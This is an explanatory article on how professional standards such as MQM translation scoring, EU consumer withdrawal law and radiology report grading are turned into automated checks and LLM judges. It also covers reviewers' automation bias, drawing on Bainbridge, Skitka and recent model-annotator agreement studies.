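# Automated quality tests for AI-generated professional work, and reviewers' deference to them

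## What does it mean to turn a professional standard into an automated test?

A *professional standard* is a rule a profession uses to judge whether work is acceptable. Translators count errors against an agreed list of error types, and lawyers ask whether a document complies with the law of the place where it will apply. People long applied such standards mainly by reading the work. AI systems now draft contracts, translations and reports faster than experts can read them, and firms increasingly write part of the standard as a program that tests the draft before or while an expert reads it.

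An *automated check* is a program, such as a spell checker, that examines a piece of work against one or more criteria and returns a *verdict*, which may be a pass or fail, a score or a marked error. The programmer has to decide what the program will look at and exactly what will count as a match, and a rule that a professional applies without much thought can require several such decisions. For example, the figures in a translation must agree with the original, but one thousand five hundred is written as 1,500 in English and 1.500 in German. A program that requires identical characters will reject the correct German figure. If the programmer makes it ignore punctuation, it will accept 1.500 but also 15,00, which means fifteen in German.

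Rejecting the correct 1.500 is a *false alarm*, which occurs when a check rejects sound work or marks it as faulty. Accepting 15,00 is a *false pass*, which occurs when a check accepts faulty work or leaves a fault unmarked. A better program can reduce both, but it still can't detect that a translator turned "must" into "may", because it only compares figures. The kinds of fault a check can detect are its *coverage*, and it always misses faults outside that coverage.

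### A sales contract for Germany

Suppose an American firm that sells kitchen appliances online wants to start selling to consumers in Germany. An AI system translates its English sales contract into German and adapts it to German law. A lawyer or translator must sign off on the result before the firm puts it on its website.

The AI system has to both translate the contract and adapt it. A translation should be faithful to the original, but an adaptation has to depart from it wherever the law differs. For example, the American contract may give the buyer no right to return a working appliance, whereas consumers in the European Union who buy goods online can generally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery. A perfectly faithful translation would therefore be a bad German contract, and a check that only compares the German text with the English one will tend to flag a necessary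 new clause as a mistake.

### Six kinds of check

The most mechanical check is a format test, which needs the document and a description of its required format. It can establish that the file opens, that each of the original's 24 clauses has a counterpart, that dates follow the German order and that no placeholder for the seller's address remains. The test would detect that the AI system had dropped clause 17, but not that clause 17 was present and made no sense.

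A lookup compares something in the document with an outside source, such as the original contract, a company register, a database of statutes or a list of approved terms. The list of terms matters in this contract because the English word "warranty" has two German counterparts. *Gewährleistung* refers to the rights the law gives a buyer when goods are defective, while a *Garantie* is a promise that a seller or manufacturer adds voluntarily. A lookup can establish that the contract uses the term on the list, but not that the term is right for this clause. If nobody has updated the list for years, the check will pass outdated wording.

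Recalculation needs the figures in the document and the formula that connects them. If a contract requires twelve instalments of €49.90 but gives the total as €589.80, the program calculates €598.80 and rejects the contract. A pass shows that the figures agree with one another, but they can all still be wrong, for instance because the AI system copied the American prices and changed only the currency sign.

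An executable legal rule is a provision of law rewritten as conditions and consequences that a computer can evaluate. For example, the rule for the right of withdrawal might be: if the buyer is a consumer, the parties made the contract online and no exception applies, then the withdrawal period must last at least 14 days and must not start before delivery. To apply the rule, the program needs the facts as separate entries (type of buyer, sales channel, length of the period, starting event), which a person or another program must extract from the contract. A pass shows only that the facts as entered satisfy the rule as written. If a clause grants 14 days from the date of the *order*, but the extraction step records "14 days from delivery" because most contracts have that wording, the clause will pass even though it breaks the law.

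A trained quality metric predicts how people would score a translation. Developers build it by fitting a statistical model to translations that people have already scored, some of them with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used list of translation error types with a scoring method. The model needs the original and the translation, and some versions also need a reference translation by a person. A high score shows that the text resembles translations that human raters scored well, but any given sentence may still be wrong. The new withdrawal clause may also lower the score simply because the English contract has nothing that corresponds to it.

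The *LLM judge* is the most interpretive of the six. It is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) prompted to apply criteria to a piece of work and return a verdict. The criteria often come as a *rubric*, a list, often weighted, that an expert has written for grading one task or kind of task. A rubric for this contract might require, among other things, that a buyer without legal training can tell from the text how to withdraw. The judge needs the contract, the rubric and any background needed for the question, such as the original and the relevant German provisions. It can address questions that the other five cannot, such as whether clause 9 contradicts clause 14. A pass is correspondingly weaker evidence, because it shows only that this model, with this prompt, returned a favourable verdict. The value of that verdict depends on how often the model's verdicts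 have matched those of experts on similar contracts, which somebody has to measure.

The tests in this range therefore become less certain as their questions get broader, from recalculation, which settles a narrow question conclusively, to an LLM judge, which gives an uncertain answer to a broad one. A test can also combine kinds. A language model may extract the inputs for an executable rule, in which case a pass from the rule is only as reliable as the extraction. If the firm runs all six kinds and displays the results as a column of green marks, the lawyer sees the same mark for a sum that is certainly right and for an opinion that is probably right.

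### What a green mark can mean

The lawyer can take the marks to mean that the contract met the listed criteria, that it is correct, or that it is fit for its purpose. Engineers call checking the listed criteria verification. *Verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines it as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The definition comes from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, a vocabulary of quality management, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced. The evidence can come from an inspection, alternative calculations or a review of documents, so a lookup or a recalculation fits the definition. An LLM judge fits it less well, because one can dispute whether a model's opinion is objective evidence that a requirement has been met.

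Verification covers only the specified requirements. If nobody listed the starting date of the withdrawal period as a criterion, a contract that wrongly counts the 14 days from the order can pass every check. A correct contract has no faults in translation or law, including those nobody thought to list. No finite set of checks can establish that, although good coverage can make it likely.

A correct contract may still be unfit for its purpose. Suppose the firm plans to sell water filters by subscription in Germany, but its American contract covers only single purchases. Every sentence and provision of the German version could be correct, and the firm would still lack the contract it needs. A quality glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes a nonconformity, the general term for failing a requirement, from a defect, which is the failure to fulfil a requirement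 related to an intended or specified use. It warns that this distinction has legal connotations, particularly in product liability. The glossary also notes that fulfilling every requirement a customer has agreed to does not necessarily satisfy the customer. The firm and its lawyer therefore cannot ensure that the contract suits its purpose merely by agreeing on the list of checks beforehand.

Fitness for purpose also applies to the checks themselves. The IAEA considers measuring equipment confirmed only once someone has demonstrated and documented that it is fit for its intended use, taking into account its range, its resolution and the largest error that the use permits. Similarly, a quality metric that reliably ranks translation systems over thousands of sentences may be far too coarse to show whether one liability clause is safe to publish.

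### Deference and automation bias

*Deference* means accepting a verdict or an answer without examining the matter oneself, whether or not that is reasonable. Once the check has recalculated the instalments and passed them, a lawyer who does not multiply them out again is sensibly deferring to it. *Automation bias* is the narrower case in which deference to an automated system leads a person into an error that other available evidence would have prevented.

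Papers define automation bias differently. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on large language models in infectious-disease medicine, uses the term for users' tendency to defer, whether or not the deference is justified. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, so the term itself implies that the reliance is excessive. The narrower definition lets researchers ask when deference is justified. It also makes bias harder to prove, because a researcher has to show that the person made an error and had access to evidence against the system's verdict.

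In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka defines two kinds of error that result from automation bias. An *omission error* happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid fails to detect it. The lawyer makes one if she signs the contract without noticing that the withdrawal period wrongly runs from the order, because the checks left that clause unmarked, even though she has the statute open in another window. A *commission error* happens when people follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other information, or despite contradictory information. Suppose the list of terms gives only *Garantie* for "warranty", so the lookup marks a correct *Gewährleistung* as an error. A translator makes a commission error by accepting the suggested replacement without reading the clause, or by reading it, seeing that it deals with the buyer's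 statutory rights, and accepting the replacement anyway. In either case, the contract now presents rights that the law guarantees as a voluntary promise by the seller.

A false pass by the check leads to an omission error only if the reviewer relies on it and misses the fault. A lawyer who reads the clause against the statute will find the wrong starting date even if the check passed it. Not every missed fault is an omission error, since tired lawyers also overlook clauses in contracts that no program has checked. To show that the aid contributed to the miss, a researcher needs a comparison group that works on the same material without one. Skitka made this comparison with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Those with the aid did better overall but missed more of the events that it failed to announce. The terms *omission* and *commission* are now used well outside aviation. *Automation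 bias in electronic prescribing* applies them to doctors' drug alerts, which are automated checks on professional work, much like the contract checks.

Reviewers may be especially likely to defer to a test result when it is a pass. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias among clinicians as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, the medical equivalent of a pass. LLM judges raise a further concern because they can give well-written reasons for their verdicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language from generative models makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

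### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Research under the name "automation bias" began in aviation, as aircraft makers handed navigation, fuel planning and fault detection to flight computers. Skitka's group worked on it with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center. A classic description of the underlying problem had already come from process control, the field concerned with running industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can worsen the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove.

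Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to design them out of the system. But designers make errors too, and they leave operators whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators are then left mostly to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may now be an inexperienced one. Operators who only monitor also lack a current sense of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this sense. Takeover is also likely to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

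Bainbridge argued that monitoring is harder than it looks. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working properly. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that designers install the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does, then ask the operator to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only decide whether the results look acceptable.

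Later writers have mostly extended this account. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three domains that depend on technology and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) noted that researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, a decline in attention to a system one is supposed to monitor, and proposed a single model for both. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputed the designer's original premise. It argued that the variability of human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a liability, is an asset, and that few of the engineers' own remedies would work without it.

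Part of the argument is weaker for the lawyer with the German contract than for Bainbridge's operator. The contract does not change while she reads it, and she can compare a withdrawal clause with the statute in a few minutes. The firm may have bought the checks because they are cheap and fast, not because it believes they apply German consumer law better than she does. Bainbridge also concluded that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The points about skill and attention carry over more directly. A translator who has only reviewed drafts that already passed may never learn enough to catch a false pass, and a lawyer can tick a box beside a clause without taking in what it says, much as an operator can copy a number into a log.

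Checking everything again can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

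## How does a list of error types become a quality score?

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a method for turning a translator's notes on individual errors into a score, and the score into a pass or fail. A research project funded by the European Union published MQM in 2014, and a voluntary group of specialists, the MQM Council, has developed it since 2016. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) presents the council's current version, which evaluators can apply to human or machine translations.

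### Marking the errors

MQM sorts errors into seven dimensions: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Each dimension has types, and some types have subtypes. Accuracy, for example, includes addition, omission and mistranslation. Mistranslation includes false friends, words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. The full list is long, so users normally select the types they need or start from a ready-made selection, MQM-Core.

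The error types have narrow definitions. Accuracy means that the translation matches the original, even if the original is false or unlawful. Unless the firm's instructions call for an adaptation, an evaluator who applies this definition strictly would mark the withdrawal clause in the German contract as an addition error, even though the law requires the clause.

The evaluator compares the translation with the original, marks each stretch of wrong text, called an *error span*, and gives it a type and a severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a page of an online MQM tutorial, lists four severity levels with default multipliers: 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for the most serious, usually called critical. Each error type also has a weight, normally 1. A project manager might raise the weight of terminology errors to 2 for a contract, where a wrong term can change the parties' rights.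 These numbers are conventions that a project can change. According to the tutorial, no metric suits every translation, because an error may be critical in one project and minor in another.

### From marks to a score

Each error costs its severity multiplier times the weight of its type. The sum of these costs is the *penalty total*. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a later page of the tutorial, works through a case with three minor errors of one type, seven minor errors of another, and two major errors of a type with a weight of 2. The minor errors cost 3 and 7 points and the major ones cost 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, so the penalty total is 30. The evaluator then divides by the number of words, usually those of the original, and subtracts the result from 1. On a scale of 100:

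raw score = 100 × (1 − penalty total ÷ number of words)

Suppose the firm's contract has 1,000 words and all weights are 1. An evaluator finds two major errors. The German translation changes "must" to "may" in the clause requiring the seller to replace a defective appliance, and it uses *Garantie* in a clause about the buyer's statutory rights. She also finds six minor errors, mostly clumsy phrases and misplaced commas. The penalty total is 2 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 16, and the raw score is 98.4. If the firm accepts at most 15 penalty points per 1,000 words, the contract fails.

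A second evaluator finds the same eight errors but grades *Garantie* as minor, because the rest of the clause makes clear which rights it means. The penalty total is 5 + 7 = 12, the raw score is 98.8, and the contract passes. The evaluators disagree only about the severity of one error, which changes the penalty total by four points. If either had graded that error as critical, it would have added 25 points to the total and failed the contract by itself.

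Dividing by length makes long and short translations comparable, but it also reduces the weight of serious errors in longer texts. If the contract had another 1,000 words of standard clauses, all translated without error, the same 16 points would give a raw score of 99.2, even though the buyer would still have lost the right to a replacement. Raw scores for good translations also cluster near 100, so the MQM Council offers a calibrated score that spreads out the range around the pass mark.

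Researchers who compare translation systems commonly use different weights: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. If two of the six minor errors in the contract are misplaced commas, the total under these weights is 10 + 4 + 0.2 = 14.2, so the contract now passes on the first evaluator's marks. A reviewer who doesn't know which weights were used can therefore learn little from a score.

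Once the errors are marked, a program can calculate the score without error. The documentation of translate5, a program for managing translations, describes two ways to score translations with a large language model. In the older mode, the model reads each segment (usually a sentence) and returns a score with a written reason. In the newer one, the model only marks errors, and translate5 calculates the score from weights set by the project manager. A reviewer can see what each deduction is for and delete a wrong mark, and translate5 then recalculates the score.

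The model in translate5 also has to quote the wrong words and give the probability that they are an error. The program drops the mark if it can't find the quoted words in the translation, or if the probability is below any threshold the manager has set for that error type. A dropped mark doesn't affect the score or appear in the text, so a reviewer may see an unmarked sentence where the model reported a possible error.

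### Programs that mark the errors

Developers have automated the annotator, the person who marks the errors, in two ways. The older way is a trained quality metric that also marks errors. The best-known example, xCOMET, was trained on MQM annotations to predict both error spans and an overall score. It can compare a translation with the original, a human reference translation or both. Its larger version has 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes GemSpanEval, made by further training Google's general language model Gemma 3 on public annotations. GemSpanEval writes out each error with its severity and category. If the wrong word occurs several times in the text, it also writes out the neighbouring words so that a program can find the right occurrence.

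The other way is to give a general language model the instructions that human annotators receive. Kocmi and Federmann tried a simple version in 2023 with GEMBA, a set of prompts for getting a score from OpenAI's models. Later versions, such as GEMBA-MQM, had the model list errors. *HiMATE* (2025) divides the task among several cooperating copies of a model. In a test on Chinese-to-English translations using a small OpenAI model, it located errors better than GEMBA-MQM and had an F1 score about 89% higher than the best earlier system in the comparison.

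*F1* is the usual measure of how well two sets of marks match. It combines precision, the share of the program's marks that match a person's, with recall, the share of the person's marks that the program found. Suppose a translator marks 20 errors and a program marks 10, of which 5 match hers. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. If the two sets matched completely, F1 would be 1. Studies use different rules for what counts as a match, so their F1 scores are not directly comparable.

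### How closely models and annotators agree

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), three researchers at Apple, made the broadest comparison so far in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They gave four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) much the same guidelines as the human annotators. The main MQM prompt defined 21 error categories and two severity levels. An error was major if it might confuse or mislead the reader by significantly changing the meaning.

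The researchers used three sets of translations. Apple's set covers 70 language pairs, mostly with 100 or 200 passages each. The passages come from web pages and are typically about 140 words long, and two annotators marked each one. The other two sets come from WMT, an annual conference where researchers test translation systems and the programs that evaluate them. The 2023 set has three rounds of MQM annotation for English to German and Chinese to English. The 2025 set covers 14 language pairs and uses Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler scheme in which annotators mark errors as major or minor, without categorizing them, and choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

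The researchers compared scores using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. A common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667. The researchers first calculated alpha for the human annotators, then replaced one of them with a model and recalculated it.

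Nearly all the MQM agreement values were below 0.667, both among people and between people and models. Human annotators reached 0.667 with each other in only a few of the 70 language pairs, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. Gemini's agreement with the annotators was significantly higher than their agreement with each other in 25 pairs, significantly lower in 7, and not significantly different in the other 38. GPT-OSS's agreement was significantly higher in 25 pairs and lower in 11, Qwen's was higher in 10 and lower in 18, and DeepSeek's was higher in 3 and lower in 55.

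Twenty of Gemini's 25 better results were in language pairs that did not include English, such as French to Chinese, where the human annotators agreed least. A model can exceed a low level of human agreement and still be unreliable, and Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such results as proof that it can replace a person. People compared better with Gemini under the simpler ESA scheme. Across 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, Gemini's agreement was significantly higher than theirs in 8 and significantly lower in 20.

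The table shows where the models did poorly on individual marks. It gives F1 for selected categories on Apple's 70 language pairs. In the top row, two marks match if they overlap at all. The category rows also require the same category or severity.

| What the annotators marked | Two people | Gemini and a person | Other three models and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.23–0.28 |
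| Major errors | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Minor errors | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Mistranslation | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Omission | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Punctuation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Date format | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Currency format | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.12 |
| Name format | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Passage without errors | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.00–0.14 |

Gemini matched or slightly exceeded the human level on mistranslations and major errors but fell clearly behind on minor ones. Almaghout and colleagues consider minor errors increasingly important, because good translation systems now differ mainly in those. People also had trouble judging severity. On the 2023 set they agreed better on major errors than on minor ones (0.45 against 0.33), but on the 70 language pairs they agreed better on minor ones. The dispute over *Garantie* in the contract is therefore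 ordinary, and it concerns the errors that each take five points off the score.

The models scored lowest on rare categories. On the 2023 set, all four scored zero on untranslated text, faulty currency formats and several other types. The human scores for some of these were also close to zero, so the small number of cases may be part of the problem. On the 70 language pairs, however, people agreed about twice as well as the models did on date and currency formats. A firm doesn't need a language model for those errors, since an ordinary format test can find a date in the wrong order.

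The models also had trouble giving the position of each error. The prompt asked for the error's first and last character, but for every model at least 80% of the positions did not match the words it quoted. The researchers instead searched for the quoted words and used the first place they occurred. They also left out passages for which any model returned an unreadable answer, about 5% of the 70-pair set, so the results somewhat overstate how well the models would do in daily use.

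Other choices may have made the models look worse. The main results rest on one prompt per scheme, with no examples, and the three models other than Gemini ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.2, on 225 machine-translated exam questions in nine languages. Its F1 against a professional's marks was 0.55, compared with 0.28 for xCOMET and 0.13 to 0.23 for three other language models. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. But GPT-5.2's results ranged from 0.34 in one language to 0.78 in another, and only one professional annotated each language, so nobody knows how well a second professional would have scored against the first.

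### Locating the wrong words

WMT's 2025 competition included a task on locating translation errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared each program's marks with a human annotator's, character by character, and gave half credit when a program marked the right place but assigned the wrong severity. GemSpanEval had the best average F1, 13.5%, followed by the larger xCOMET with 12.6%. The organisers reported 47.5% for a second human annotator.

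The second annotator's published results for the 14 language pairs average about 40%, not the 47.5% given as the human average, and a few translations that failed completely push even the 40% up. Translations into Maasai were often so bad that annotators marked whole passages as wrong, and the second annotator scored 93% on them. When the target was Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri or Serbian, some systems used the wrong dialect, language or script. Without those four languages, the second annotator averages about 27% and GemSpanEval about 10%. For English to Japanese and English to Chinese, the second annotator reached only 12%, barely ahead of the best program. People still did considerably better overall, but mostly on a task where they also disagreed with each other.

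About 28% of the text that GemSpanEval marked matched the human annotation, but it found only 11% of the text that the person had marked. AIP, a program that used OpenAI's reasoning models, found 20%, but only 10% of what it marked matched. A reviewer who looks only at marked passages will therefore miss more errors with a cautious program like GemSpanEval and read more false alarms with one like AIP.

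### Does the disagreement come from language itself?

Lommel and colleagues argue that low agreement on small samples is inherent to translation evaluation rather than a defect. A text conveys its author's meaning imperfectly, and readers interpret it according to their education, profession and culture, so two competent linguists can disagree about whether a phrase is wrong, where the error begins and how serious it is. On this view, a single automatic score for a sentence hides the other valid readings. Lommel and colleagues conclude that scoring single sentences makes no sense, whatever the method. They expect agreement to rise when trained and monitored evaluators assess larger samples.

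The argument fits much of the evidence. Agreement was low among both Apple's annotators and those who marked the WMT data, even though the two groups worked on different platforms under different management. A single careless contractor or badly designed screen is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

However, ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because agreement also depends heavily on who annotates and what they have to do. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Apple's two rounds of annotation agreed at about the level of chance or worse. Hindi is unlikely to be so much more ambiguous than German that ambiguity alone explains such low agreement. Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which Almaghout and colleagues took as a sign that one round was faulty. They also suspect that gaps in expertise or training caused the low agreement in language pairs without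 English.

Training seems to make annotators more consistent. *SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) adapted MQM to Chinese languages, with nine error types and two severity levels. Its Mandarin annotators each marked 50 practice sentences, discussed them with a lead annotator and then marked 50 more. The researchers judged the second round clearly more consistent, though they had not yet calculated an agreement coefficient, which would be stronger evidence. Still, if the inconsistency had come purely from ambiguity in the language, discussion would not have reduced it.

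The Egyptian Arabic translations show that people can agree very well on a short passage. About 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, although the task called for Egyptian Arabic. The ESA instructions told annotators to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. The people did so, and their alpha was above 0.90 in every subject area, because the fault was plain and the rule left no room for interpretation. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, so their alpha with the people was negative. The models' mistake would have been hard to establish if the people had disagreed as much as usual.

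These data can't show whether agreement rises with length, because most of Apple's passages were shorter than about 250 words, which Lommel and colleagues regard as too small a sample for ordinary scoring. Length may even make it harder for annotators to agree on which passages have no errors, because a longer passage gives them more chances to find a small fault. Almaghout and colleagues suggest this as a reason such agreement was rare.

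Lommel and colleagues also claim that language models cannot annotate errors well because they don't understand text and cannot reason in a general way. This part of the argument is weak, because one can measure how often a model marks the same errors as a professional, and GPT-5.2 matched professionals far more often than the older models did. The point about ambiguity is stronger, and it applies to any annotator. Ambiguity explains some of the disagreement, probably most of it where the error is a matter of style. Poor training and vague rules also explain some of it, and a firm can improve both.

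### Counting errors in radiology reports

Radiologists write reports describing what they see in medical images, and AI systems can now draft these reports. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a program that grades a draft by comparing it with a radiologist's report on the same image. The program looks for six types of error. The draft may report a finding that is absent, miss one that is present, or give a finding the wrong location or severity. It may also mention a comparison with an earlier image that the radiologist did not make, or omit one that the radiologist did. The program counts an error as clinically significant if it could change a decision about the patient, and otherwise as insignificant.

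The formula divides by findings instead of words:

GREEN score = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

If a draft matches the radiologist on four findings and contains one significant error, it scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the program grades that error as insignificant, the score rises to 1, because insignificant errors don't lower it. Severity matters even more here than in MQM, where a minor error still deducts a point. A draft with no matched findings scores 0.

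To build the program, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and list the errors. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate GPT-4's answers, so a hospital could run it without sending patient data elsewhere. The program therefore learned to judge the severity of errors from GPT-4, and radiologists took part only when the researchers tested it.

For the test, six radiologists had counted the errors in 200 pairs of reports. The GREEN score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with their total counts, while the radiologists' correlations with one another ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The program's count of all errors, significant or not, correlated at 0.79 with theirs. It did less well on significant errors, where its count differed from an individual radiologist's by an average of about 1.0 error per report, compared with about 0.8 between two radiologists.

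These figures look much better than the ones for translation, but they measure only agreement on the number of errors, which is easier to reach. A program and a radiologist who each count three errors agree perfectly, even if none of the errors are the same. The translation studies also measured whether the marks fell on the same words.

Developers have since built similar graders on larger models. *RadEval* (2025), a collection of evaluation methods for radiology reports, describes two of them. CheXprompt uses a GPT model to sort errors into six types much like GREEN's, and RadFact uses one to check each sentence of a draft against the radiologist's report. Like GREEN, both need a report that a radiologist has already written. A hospital can use these graders to measure how good a drafting system is on old cases, but not to check the draft for a new patient whose image no radiologist has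 read.

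## How are legal and jurisdictional rules turned into checks?

A program that applies a legal rule can derive the answer from the rule and the facts, so it doesn't need a model answer, as the graders for radiology reports do. Someone first has to encode the law as an executable rule, which supporters call *rules as code*, and extract the facts from the document. The program then derives the conclusion, a step called *inference*.

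Inference is the reliable step because the same rule and facts always lead to the same conclusion, and a lawyer can trace which conditions produced it. But the program will apply a badly encoded rule or a wrong fact just as consistently.

### The right of withdrawal, condition by condition

The withdrawal clause in the firm's German contract must comply with the EU's Consumer Rights Directive. EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) gives the text as it stood on 28 May 2022. A directive binds the member states, which write it into their own law, so a check for Germany should ultimately follow the German Civil Code. The Code and the Directive should rarely differ on withdrawal, because Article 4 forbids national rules that are stricter or laxer than the Directive unless the Directive allows them.

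The right to withdraw has three main conditions. The buyer must be a consumer, meaning a person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. The parties must have made the contract at a distance, under an organised sales scheme and without meeting in person. The contract must not fall under any of the exceptions in Article 16. If all three conditions hold, the buyer can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason.

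For goods, the period runs from the day the buyer takes physical possession. If items ordered together arrive separately, it starts when the buyer receives the last item. For regular deliveries, such as a subscription to water filters, it starts with the first delivery.

Suppose a buyer orders a kettle and a toaster on Thursday 3 September 2026. The kettle arrives on Monday 7 September and the toaster on Saturday 12 September. The law firm Osborne Clarke, summarising the European Commission's guidance, explains that the period begins on the day after the last delivery, so the fourteenth day is Saturday 26 September. Under *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), which governs time limits in EU law, weekends count, but a period that would end on a weekend or public holiday continues to the end of the next working day. Luxembourg's official guide, Guichet.lu's *Right to withdraw after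 entering into a distance contract or off-premises contract*, applies the same extension to withdrawals. The calculation is therefore:

last day = arrival of the last item + 14 days, moved to the next working day if necessary

The buyer has until the end of Monday 28 September. A program that counted from the order would have set the deadline at 17 September, and one that counted from the first parcel would have set it at 21 September.

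Even this calculation depends on which region's public holidays apply. If the toaster arrived on 23 December 2026, the fourteenth day would be 6 January, a public holiday in Bavaria but not in Berlin. The program therefore needs a regional calendar, and someone has to choose the region.

The table shows what a program needs for each part of the rule.

| Part of the rule | What the program needs | Kind of step |
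|---|---|---|
| Period of at least 14 days | The number in the clause | Fact from the document, then arithmetic |
| Correct starting event | The wording of the clause | Fact from the document |
| Last day for a given sale | Delivery dates and a calendar | Arithmetic |
| Buyer is a consumer | The purpose of the purchase | Interpretation if the buyer uses the goods for both home and work |
| Distance contract | How the parties made the sale | Usually a plain fact, but interpretation if they also met |
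| Goods "clearly personalised" | How the seller made the goods | Interpretation in borderline cases |
| Sealed goods unsuitable for return for hygiene reasons | The type of goods and whether the buyer opened them | Interpretation |
| Version in force | The country and the date of the contract | Lookup |

Some of these facts, such as who the buyers are and when their parcels will arrive, are not in the contract, because it will govern thousands of future sales. A program can still test the clause by searching for a possible sale in which the clause gives the buyer less than the law does. If the clause starts the period with the first parcel, the order for the kettle and toaster is such a sale. A clause that grants 30 days is lawful, because the Directive lets traders offer more than it requires, but a check written as "equals 14 days" instead of "at least 14 days" would wrongly flag it.

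### Countries and dates

The Directive leaves member states a few choices, such as extending the period to 30 days for contracts that result from unsolicited visits to a consumer's home or from sales excursions. This doesn't affect a firm that sells only online, but it would if the firm sent salespeople door to door. The European Commission publishes the choices each country has reported, and its index lists notifications from Germany in 2014 and 2022. The program also needs to know which country's law applies. A recital of *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) leaves that to a separate law, the Rome I Regulation.

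The rule also changes over time. According to Eurlexa's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), an amending directive has applied since 19 June 2026. De Smedt, a lawyer at Loyens & Loeff, explains that online traders must now give consumers a prominent "withdrawal button" that lets them leave a contract in two steps. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* reproduces the amendments, which also require sellers to tell buyers about the button.

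A withdrawal clause that was complete on 18 June 2026 could therefore be incomplete the next day, and a check written earlier would still pass it. If a seller doesn't give the required information about withdrawal, Article 10 extends the withdrawal period by 12 months, or until 14 days after the buyer receives the information, if that is sooner. Read literally, this covers the new information about the button, so the buyer of the toaster might be able to return it until late September 2027.

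National laws don't always change on time. Shortly before the June date, the Belgian legal site Lexgo reported that France and Germany had adopted the change but Belgium had not. The European Commission lists further amendments to the Directive that apply from 27 September 2026. A program therefore has to store each version of a law with its country and dates, and somebody has to keep these records up to date.

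### Statutes as logic programs

The classic attempt to encode a whole statute came from Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a form that Prolog, a programming language based on logic, could run. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions: A if B₁ and B₂ and so on. Section 1(1) of the act makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect a citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled there. In simplified form, the encoded rule was:

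x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK on date y, y is on or after the date the act took effect, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y

To establish the conclusion, the program tries to establish each condition, either from other rules or from the user's answers.

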